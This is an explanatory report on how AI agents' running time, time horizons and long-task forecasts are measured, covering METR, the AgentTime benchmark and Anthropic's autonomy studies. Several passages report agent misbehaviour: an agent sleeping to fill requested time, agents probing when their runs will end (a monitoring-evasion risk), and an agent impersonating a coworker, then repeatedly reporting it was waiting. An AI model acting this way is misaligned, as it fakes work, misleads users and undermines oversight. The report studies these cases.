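Measuring an agent's wall-clock time takes only a timer, while baseline time requires paid professionals or expert guesses. But wall-clock time is harder to interpret, because it depends on the hardware, the tools and the people around the agent as well as on the task.

### What sets the running time

An agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a command, a tool carries out the command, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. Leaving out the reading, the running time of one agent is

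wall-clock time = steps × (tokens per step / tokens per second + tool time per step) + time waiting for people

In the invented bug fix, the agent's 25 minutes could consist of 60 steps of 25 seconds each. In each step, the model could spend 5 seconds writing 400 tokens at 80 tokens per second, and the tools could take the other 20 seconds. This writing speed is realistic, since *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured about 80 tokens per second for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of exam questions.

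Serving the model twice as fast would save this agent only two and a half minutes, because the tools take up 20 of the run's 25 minutes. Five runs of a ten-minute test suite would add 50 minutes. Waiting an hour for the maintainer to answer one question would lengthen the run from 25 minutes to 85.

Splitting the 60 steps between two agents would halve the wall-clock time, to 12.5 minutes, if neither had to wait for the other.

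METR's statement that agents are typically several times faster than people applies only to tasks the agents complete. It isn't an average for all attempts, since an agent that fails may give up after a minute or keep going until it reaches the test's limit. Many agents take fewer actions than engineers and write code much faster.

METR publishes no exact running times because they depend so much on the provider and set-up. For example, when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 on the same tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in OpenAI's Codex, it ran a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex. On the exam questions, the model generated tokens at the same speed in both but wrote 1.6 times as many in Codex. The Codex runs also went through a different provider, which may account for part of the difference.

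If an agent works five times faster than a person in one set-up, it would finish a 4-hour task in 48 minutes. In a second set-up where the same model takes 1.7 times as long, it would need about 82 minutes.

### How long agents work between human turns

In practice, most uninterrupted stretches of agent work are very short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in one turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months.

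The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work.

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts actions instead of minutes in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. On average, each prompt led to about 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and some prompts led to more than 100. Prompts from people who knew their subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices, so the length of a run partly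 reflects the user's expertise.

A turn can be short even when the agent could have continued. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a request (13%), and to ask for passwords or other access (12%). Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

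Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, stepping in when something went wrong.

Anthropic concludes that its models could work with more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is measured in human working time, with the 99.9th-percentile turn, which ran for about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two are not directly comparable, and the comparison only weakly supports its conclusion. An agent working about seven times as fast as a person could finish a 5-hour task in 42 minutes, so the longest turns may already include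 work that would take a person hours.

Long turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This is better evidence, because it suggests that users were slowly learning to delegate more. But people also adopt new models gradually, which would smooth out a jump.

Turn length is an ambiguous measure of progress. Harder requests make turns longer, but a more capable model finishes the same request sooner, and an agent that divides its work among subagents (other agents it starts) finishes sooner still. The median turn could therefore stay at 45 seconds even if agents did considerably more work in that time.

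Both studies describe interactive use by early 2026. Many of the longest runs probably happen with nobody watching. The second study excludes such use, although Anthropic calls it a substantial share of activity. Controlled tests cover longer runs. RE-Bench allows up to eight hours, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for up to 60 hours.

### Adding up the time of many agents

OpenAI publishes the combined running time of its agents, which can exceed 24 hours in a day. It reported that before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday, or four hours.

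At eight hours each, 5.7 agent-workdays are 45.6 hours. A day has only 24 hours, so at least two agents must have been running at once for much of it. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of four or more agents running at once. In OpenAI's August data, such peaks included subagents as well as agents that people started directly.

The following invented day adds up to exactly 5.7 agent-workdays.

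| Runs in one day | Number | Length of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging training code | 1 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Writing analysis scripts | 2 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Subagents searching the code | 6 | 1.5 hours | 9 hours |
| Watching a training run overnight | 1 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Short requests | 43 | 12 minutes | 8.6 hours |
| All runs | 53 | | 45.6 hours |

The typical run on this day lasts 12 minutes. The longest lasts 12 hours, most of which the agent spends waiting for the training run. Four agents that each ran for 11.4 hours would give the same total, as would about 91 half-hour runs. Readers can therefore learn little from the average about how long any one agent worked, and nothing about whether an agent could complete a six-day task.

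eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about the August figure: 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 agent-hours, and no single AI did three days of research in one day.

According to OpenAI, the top 1% of daily Codex users at the company regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work per day by June 2026. That takes at least three agents, even if some run around the clock. Parallel use seems less common outside the company's research staff. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that just over 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

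The amount of work in an agent-workday also varies. OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily agent use at more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the list prices that outside customers pay. That value rose about fourfold while running time rose less than twofold. The comparison is loose because the dollar figures are medians and the running times are averages. Still, an agent can produce very different amounts of text in an hour, and the price of the model it uses can vary too.

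The 5.7 agent-workdays could therefore equal far more or far less than 5.7 days of human labour. If agents worked five times as fast as people and all their work was useful, the total would equal about 28 human workdays. If they spent most of the time waiting or producing work that researchers threw away, it could equal less than one.

### Asking an agent to work for a set time

A user can tell an agent to keep working until morning. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how well agents follow such requests, an ability they call duration-following. Their benchmark, AgentTime, has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, software engineering, document editing, web research and automated AI research.

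The researchers gave each agent every task three times and asked it to work for a different duration each time. Each duration was usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so that an agent would sometimes have too little time and sometimes too much. Requested durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours across all tasks. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and ended each prompt with an instruction that began "Please work on this task for a full", followed by the duration. The instruction then told the agent to do the task as well as it could in that time.

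Each run started with no memory of the others. The agents could check a clock, but a timer outside their working environment recorded the official time. Nobody told an agent to continue if it stopped early. A hidden cut-off ended any run that reached twice the longest duration requested for that task, and it ended 41 runs.

The researchers tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at the highest reasoning setting. They counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested running time.

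| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 659 | 666 | 666 |
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

The typical error is the geometric mean of the factor by which runs missed the requested running time. An agent asked to run for 10 minutes would stop after about 3.5 or 29 minutes if it had Fable's typical error, and after about 8.5 or 12 minutes if it had Astra's.

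The last row comes from comparing runs of the same task. If running time grows as the requested duration raised to the power s, an agent that follows requests perfectly has s = 1, and one that ignores them has s = 0. The values were 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra. For Fable, a request 16 times as long corresponds to a run about 1.9 times as long (16^0.24 ≈ 1.9). Comparing runs across different tasks would raise Fable's s to 0.59, because the researchers requested longer durations for harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

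Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. When asked to work for the shortest time set for each task, it ran over in 79% of cases. When asked for the longest, it stopped early in 89% of cases, typically after 30% of the requested time. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one such task, a programming contest problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes, all less than half the time requested.

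Astra's misses were mostly small overruns, especially on the shortest requests. Stopping early is usually a more serious fault than running over for someone planning to leave an agent alone overnight. Both OpenAI models did well on this measure. Astra lasted at least 95% of the requested time in 97% of its runs and Sol did so in 87%, compared with 45% for Fable.

The software around the model explains only a small part of the difference. The researchers ran Fable and Astra in both Claude Code and Codex on 34 tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. Changing the model shifted the exponent s by about 0.7, while changing the software shifted it by about 0.15. Fable was on time in only 1% of its runs in Codex and 5% in Claude Code.

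In one Codex run, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. In both programs, Fable tended to do most of its reasoning before checking the time, then count the requested period from that first check.

These results measure how well agents follow one instruction, not the longest time they can work productively. Fable and Sol had similar average scores on the tasks (55% and 56%), although Sol was on time nearly ten times as often. Astra scored 62%. On a closed question, an agent that gives the right answer and stops is arguably more useful than one that keeps working until the time is up.

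### What agents did with the extra time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also read transcripts to see whether agents that finished on time had kept working. In 14 (9%) of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command, which makes a program pause for a set period. In another 74 runs, Astra went back over work it had already done, which may or may not have been useful.

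Astra had 49 on-time runs on practical tasks, as opposed to exam questions, including all 14 sleeping runs. In another 24, it rechecked its work. Only the remaining 11 met the researchers' standard for still working near the end, which required that the result had changed in the last fifth of the run or that a job the task needed was running. All four of Fable's on-time runs on practical tasks met this standard. With so few Fable runs, the comparison mainly shows that a run can be on time without productive work near the end.

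Requesting a longer run usually did not improve the score. The longest request for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same for nearly two thirds of tasks. Astra ran about 12 times as long, and its score rose on 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%, so it must have fallen on about 13%. More time is unlikely to have made so many solutions worse, so the falls probably come largely from variation between runs, which would also produce some of the rises.

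Extra time did help on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60. Many of the other tasks were scored only as pass or fail, so the results would not show an improvement that fell short of a pass.

The benchmark provides much less evidence about multi-day runs than its 60-hour maximum suggests. Only four of its 222 tasks include requests longer than 8.3 hours. Two are public METR tasks, and in the other two, the agent has to improve a small language model by training it further. These four tasks have 35 runs in total, including some with requests as short as two hours. Nine of the 35 runs (26%) left nothing to grade because the agent had saved no result or the result was lost, compared with under 3% of runs across the whole benchmark.

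The average run in the experiment lasted about half an hour, counting repeated attempts. Astra's accuracy over minutes and hours is therefore good evidence that it can manage a run lasting an afternoon, but weak evidence about one lasting a weekend. Each agent made only one scored run for each task and duration, and the researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

Better control over running time also poses a safety risk, since an agent that knows when a run will end could change its behaviour. The paper cites an investigation into agents that used an outside signal to probe when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test for this behaviour, and they do not treat stopping early or sleeping as evidence that an agent was trying to evade monitoring.

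### Predicting and remembering running time

The researchers also asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it, then compared the answer with a separate run that had no requested duration. Forecasts were too high 83% of the time for Sol, 66% for Astra and 63% for Fable. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

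Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but it had missed requested durations by a factor of only 1.2. Meeting a requested duration is easier in one respect, because the agent can check the clock and stop at the right moment. To forecast a duration, it must know beforehand how many steps the task will need and how long each will take.

In an earlier, smaller test, the models' estimates also depended on whether the question was about a human's time or the model's own. An older version of Fable estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as the model itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long. These estimates fit METR's "several times faster", but the models may have learned that ratio from text about AI. Because the estimates differ, asking an agent "How long will this take?" is ambiguous unless the question specifies human time or agent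 time.

To test recall, the researchers asked each agent how long 23 of its finished runs had taken. With the normal session record available, the estimates were close, and Sol's typical error was 7%. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, along with the model's hidden reasoning, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6.

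Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions. On the longer practical tasks alone, the typical errors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The models seem to estimate elapsed time mainly from clocks and logs, and partly from the amount of work in the transcript. An agent's statement that it "worked for six hours" is therefore only as reliable as the timestamps it can see, and a user who needs the true figure should take it from an outside timer.

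### Required and realized horizons

Even an accurate running time does not show how much of the run the task needed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish a task's *required* horizon, which is how much work the task calls for, from its *realized* horizon, which is how much the agent actually did, in steps, tokens, hours or some other unit. In their example, a task needs 20 operations but takes 80 because the agent repeatedly fails and retries.

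A less reliable agent can run longer on the same task. Suppose each operation succeeds with probability q, and the agent repeats each failed operation until it succeeds. A task that requires 20 successful operations then takes 20/q attempts on average. At 25 seconds per attempt, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs 25 attempts, or about 10 minutes, while one that succeeds 25% of the time needs 80 attempts, or about 33 minutes.

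An agent can carry on for a long time without noticing that an operation has failed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent instead renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes without the agent having copied the code or started the server.

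The agent took 98 actions in that run, but only two, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A chart of running time would show the run as 22 minutes of autonomous work.

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the error that led to the failure occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. If a 10-hour run followed this pattern, the agents would spend more than eight hours building on an early error.

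Successful runs may look quite different, and most runs in the sample were short, typically 9 steps in one main group and 33 in the other. The annotations also came from a language model. The numbers are a reason to check what a long run produced, but they do not measure the share of agent time that is wasted.

Some tasks require an agent to wait, for example while a model trains or a long test suite runs. This waiting counts toward the task's required wall-clock time, even though the agent does almost nothing during it. It would not make the task much harder, so a 30-hour run with 28 hours of training might need less skill than a two-hour debugging session.

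Open-ended work has no clear required horizon. An agent that is making a program faster can always look for another improvement, so the run lasts until it reaches the user's time limit, the budget runs out or the agent decides to stop. The useful measure is how the result improves over time. If an agent reaches its best result in hour 3 and finds nothing better by hour 30, the run shows three hours of progress, even though the agent kept working for another 27.

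Many simple steps can also add up to a long run. Wang and colleagues mention Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business over runs that exceed 20 million tokens. Each decision is simple, but keeping track of orders and deliveries over such a long period is hard. This is a real skill, but it differs from solving a problem that would take an expert days.

Judging an agent's ability from a 30-hour run requires knowing how long a person would take to do the same task, whether the result met a clear standard, and when the agent last made progress. Running time is directly useful for other purposes, such as estimating costs or deciding how often someone should check on the agent.

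## What does "multi-day" mean in published forecasts?

Most forecasts of agents that can do days or weeks of work refer to human baseline time on self-contained software tasks, at a 50% success rate. Forecasts about automating AI research usually use different criteria. Some require a higher success rate, some allow human help, and some give no duration.

### Extrapolations from METR's chart

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. In a later note for METR, Kwa says the line reaches a month in 2030. Kwa considers this date and the doubling time of six to seven months more important than any particular model's horizon.

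The month in Kwa and colleagues' forecast is human baseline time, which is how long the task would take a person. The forecast is that AI will complete such tasks with a 50% success rate and no human help, if their results carry over to real software work.

The forecast date also depends on the shape of the curve. METR compared several shapes using models released up to March 2025, and steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or doubling that keeps speeding up. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because the data showed no slowdown, so there was no basis for estimating where growth would level off.

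*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) projects when agents' horizons will reach a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear, to assess whether companies will start building software that they now buy. It states clearly that a horizon is the length, in human working time, of benchmark tasks that leading agents complete at 50% success. It estimates that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

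At that rate, and with a workyear of 2,000 hours, horizons would take about 10 months to grow from a workday to a workweek, 9 more to reach a workmonth, and another 15 to reach a workyear. The last step takes longest because a workyear is 12 workmonths, while a workmonth is only about four workweeks.

Malo and colleagues call these projections an extrapolation, not a forecast that customers will switch. In their cost model, a company that builds its own software also has to check it, move to it, host it, maintain it and pay for its failures. A longer horizon should make building cheaper, but it is an open question whether it would also reduce the cost of checking and maintenance. A workmonth horizon would therefore not by itself justify building a month's worth of software.

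### Cotra's forecast and her revision

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours, or three working days, by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The longest measured horizon was then about 5 hours. At the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, it would have reached just under 20 hours. She set her median higher because progress might have sped up.

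By March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks than to the estimate. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and converted a large game to run on a different system. She thought such jobs would take a person many weeks or months.

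Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) by the end of 2026, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it. The guess applies to tasks like those in METR's suite, which leave some details for the agent to work out. On extremely well-specified tasks such as the compiler, she thought agents had already passed 100 hours. So in the same month, an agent's horizon could be 12 hours or more than 100, depending on how precisely the task was specified.

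Cotra also questioned whether horizons longer than a few weeks mean much. Several people can share a month-long project in a way that they can't usefully share an hour of debugging, and a team would usually plan a year-long project as a series of smaller pieces. She suspects that most software projects of many person-months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may be a rare example of a true year-long task.

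If she is right, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. The date when a projection like Malo and colleagues' reaches a one-workyear horizon would then matter much less, because agents could take on a year's work long before their measured horizon reached a year. Cotra expects this to work only in part, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project.

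Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A software project of one person-year might then take only weeks, while the mathematician's conjecture might still take most of a year. A forecast about "one-year" tasks would therefore refer to much harder tasks if it used team time instead of baseline time.

### Forecasts about automating research

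The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario used METR's trend but set the success rate at 80%. The group wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person years.

Naam criticises this forecast most strongly. By his calculation, the scenario's 80% horizon is 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. However, his benchmark-based estimates for the same models are also 33 and 41 times the internal horizons. Dividing the first pair of ratios by the second shows that the scenario was about three times too high, or about one and a half doublings, on the benchmark measure it was extending. The rest of the hundredfold gap comes from comparing benchmark tasks with work that employees delegate.

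The forecast of "years" by March 2027 looks much further off. Naam gives a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, which would have to double more than six times in six months to reach even one working year. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's latest update, it would grow to about 85 hours, or two working weeks.

The scenario could reach such long horizons because it assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. A reasonable argument for this assumption is that an AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less, that happens after 80 months.

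Forecasters have little data for choosing between such numbers. Kwa accepts that growth will probably speed up eventually, but points out that changing this one setting in the group's later model can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI able to take over an AI company's programming.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier, including those for two milestones defined by comparison with human experts rather than by a number of hours. All the group's forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

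Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. A speed-up compares two calendar durations. If research goes twice as fast, a year's progress takes six months. METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic in the same month. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there.

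The short horizons that Naam found at OpenAI and Google do not contradict such an estimate, because agents that rarely finish a day's work alone can still help people work faster. He complains that outsiders cannot properly check the Anthropic study because the company made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

OpenAI does attach a duration to its "research intern," some of whose tasks would take a skilled researcher a "few days." But the definition gives no success rate and does not specify whether the researcher already knows the project.

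| Forecast | Duration | Whose time | Success rate | Kind of task | Human help during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, for 2030 | 1 month (167 working hours) | Skilled newcomer | 50% | Self-contained software and research tasks | None |
| Malo and colleagues, several dates | Workday to workyear | Skilled newcomer | 50% | Benchmark tasks, mostly software | None |
| Cotra in January, for the end of 2026 | 24 working hours | Skilled newcomer | 50% | METR's software tasks | None |
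| Cotra in March, for the end of 2026 | Over 100 working hours | Skilled newcomer | 50% | Tasks like METR's | None |
| *AI 2027*, for March 2027 | Years | Skilled person | 80% | Software tasks | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project in November, for 2027 | None | – | Good enough to replace the best researchers | AI research | Not specified |
| OpenAI's research intern, for September 2026 | "A few days" for some tasks | Skilled researcher | Not specified | Well-defined research tasks | Yes |

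### The latest measurements

METR published its most recent horizons on 20 November 2026, using the longer tasks of TH2, whose human times are mostly estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year.

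Both Faisal and Newsroom America compare this with a doubling time of four months on METR's original chart. That is close to the trend among models released since 2024, but over the whole chart, which starts in 2019, the doubling time was six to seven months. The new rate is therefore almost twice as fast as the long-run trend but only slightly faster than the recent one.

A working week is 40 hours, which was the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and less than half of her March guess. This does not settle which was better, because the year is not over and TH2 includes more open-ended tasks than the suite she had in mind.

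The week is also a rough figure. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was well within the range of the older suite, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. If TH2's estimated times were all too long or all too short by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler tried on the older suite, the 40 hours could be as low as 17 or as high as 92, which is about two working days or more than two working weeks.

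With the slope of 0.6 used in earlier examples, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. Articles could therefore describe the same agent as able to do a week's work or a day's work, depending on which horizon they report.

Horizons can be very different outside software. Using the same method, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor visual perception. If that ratio still held, a horizon of one working week in software would correspond to between 24 minutes and an hour on these screen-based tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

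The idea of a horizon does not work at all for some collections of tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need, and Kwa did not know why it did not predict success.

### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also tested work that a program cannot easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

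Models improved somewhat at evaluation design. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The researchers still found none of the models' designs useful, so the bar must be lower than what METR needs for its own research.

Training methods may explain part of the difference between this work and coding. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

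Benchmark horizons are also hard to keep realistic because any task that a program can score could also be used for training, and companies train their models heavily on such tasks. METR would have to make its scored tasks more realistic than the companies' own to avoid overstating performance on real work, and Kwa thinks that would be hard.

These results matter most for the forecasts about research. OpenAI's intern only has to do well-defined tasks, so it could succeed without being able to choose a good research question. An AI that replaces the best researchers would need that ability, and a horizon of a working week, or even a month, on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence of it.

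Nobody can yet extrapolate progress on judgement the way METR extrapolates time horizons. The new suite has only a few tasks that test judgement, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

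### Statements that an agent "worked for" hours or days

Company announcements often give the agent's own running time instead. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 had worked for about seven hours on one job, but METR estimated that model's horizon at about 1 hour 20 minutes. Anthropic later reported more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of about two hours. Both figures can be correct, since an announcement may describe one long run that went well.

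Running time can also make an achievement look smaller than it is. One of the jobs that impressed Cotra was a conversion of the game SimCity, which reportedly took four days. She estimated that such work would take a person many weeks or months, so calling it "four-day work" would understate it. The opposite mistake is possible with Sonnet 4.5's run, which a reader could easily overestimate by calling it "30-hour work".

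Malo and colleagues' paper includes three measures of time that need to be kept separate. It reports horizons in human working hours. It also describes 12 application repositories that appeared over 12 days of public development, which is calendar time. Nobody has verified the repositories' completeness or reliability. Finally, the paper cites Vibe Code Bench, a benchmark that allows a model up to five hours of running time to build a web application, and notes that the benchmark's scores do not measure METR task hours.

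Faisal's headline, "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", avoids this confusion by specifying human work. But it leaves out the success rate and the kind of task, and "can now finish" suggests that an agent would usually succeed. It would be more accurate to say that the best agents complete about half of a set of software and research tasks that METR estimates would take a person a week.

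### What counts as unsupervised?

Forecasts of long tasks often describe agents as working "autonomously" or "independently", without specifying how much human help this rules out. Kwa's unanswered question about a three-year horizon is whether it means working with a manager's usual feedback or completely alone.

The two readings require very different abilities. Three working years are 6,000 hours. If a manager meets the agent for an hour every week, the meetings take about 150 hours in total, and the agent never works more than about 40 hours before the manager can correct it. It still has to remember earlier decisions and use the manager's advice well. An agent working alone must also notice its own mistakes, including a wrong choice in the first month that causes no visible trouble until the second year.

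People can also do much of the supervision before the agent starts. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without understanding the whole might take two months. Agents with horizons of a week or two might complete the pieces if an engineer does this planning, but agents that also have to do the planning must first succeed at a two-month task. In both cases, someone who watched only the coding stage would see agents working without supervision.

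The same ambiguity affects the AI Futures Project's milestone. An AI that replaces one top researcher joins a team whose other members still discuss its plans and question its results. If a company replaced all its researchers, other AIs would have to provide that feedback. AI might be able to replace one researcher well before it could replace the whole team, so a forecast of when AI can "replace researchers" could refer to either date.

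A direct test would be to give people and agents the same long project and the same access to a manager, then repeat the experiment with fewer meetings. If the agents' results worsened much more than the people's, their horizon with a manager would poorly predict what they could do alone. The test would be expensive, since each human attempt would take weeks or months, but it would measure how much supervision a forecast assumes.

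## How far do these differences move a forecast date?

Suppose the best 50% horizon is h hours today and doubles every D months. Reaching a target of T hours takes log2(T/h) doublings, so

months to target = D × log2(T / h)

Now suppose a reader has a different duration in mind, and agents would need a horizon k times as long to satisfy it. The target becomes k × T. Because log2(kT/h) equals log2(T/h) + log2(k), the date moves by

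shift in months = D × log2(k)

The shift is the same for a forecast about a day's work as for one about a month's, because this formula contains neither T nor h. If k is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the date moves earlier.

The table uses doubling times of 3.6 months, the rate in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, and 7 months, the long-run trend.

| Change of meaning | k | Shift if D = 3.6 | Shift if D = 7 |
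|---|---|---|---|
| A "day" of 24 working hours instead of 8 | 3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| A "week" of 168 working hours instead of 40 | 4.2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% (typical gap) | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| An insider's hours instead of a newcomer's, low estimate | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| An insider's hours instead of a newcomer's, high estimate | 18 | 15 months | 29 months |
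| Screen-based computer use instead of software | 40–100 | 19–24 months | 37–47 months |

The top row applies to Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which meant three 8-hour working days. Anyone who took it to mean one working day would have expected the one-day milestone 6 to 11 months too late. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours in February, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

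Large factors produce fairly modest shifts because even a factor of 10 is only about 3.3 doublings. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defends its forecasts on this basis, saying that if the measurements were off by a factor of 10, the arrival time would change by only about 2 years. The formula gives 23 months for D = 7. But the same post puts the trend at 1 to 4 doublings a year, so a tenfold error could move the date by 10 to 40 months.

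### Several differences at once

When a forecast's terms differ from the reader's meaning in more than one way, the factors for each difference multiply, and the resulting shifts in the forecast date add up. Suppose the best 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, and a reader wants to know when agents will be able to do "a month's work".

| Meaning of "a month's work" | Months from November 2026, D = 3.6 | D = 7 |
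|---|---|---|
| 167 hours of baseline time, 50% success | 7 | 14 |
| 167 hours for an insider who is twice as fast, 50% success | 11 | 21 |
| 730 hours of baseline time (every hour in the month), 50% success | 15 | 29 |
| 167 hours of baseline time, 80% success | 16 | 31 |
| 167 hours for an insider who is twice as fast, 80% success | 19 | 38 |

All these dates assume steady doubling and apply to self-contained software tasks. In each column, the latest date is a year or two after the earliest, even though forecasters could all say "a month's work" and agree on the benchmark results.

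The choice of doubling time matters about as much as the choice of meaning, and more for distant targets. An error in k shifts the date by the same number of months however far away the target is, but an error in D adds up with every remaining doubling. With six doublings left, lowering D from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 9 months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel, one of the project's forecasters, lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. This was one of several reasons his median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

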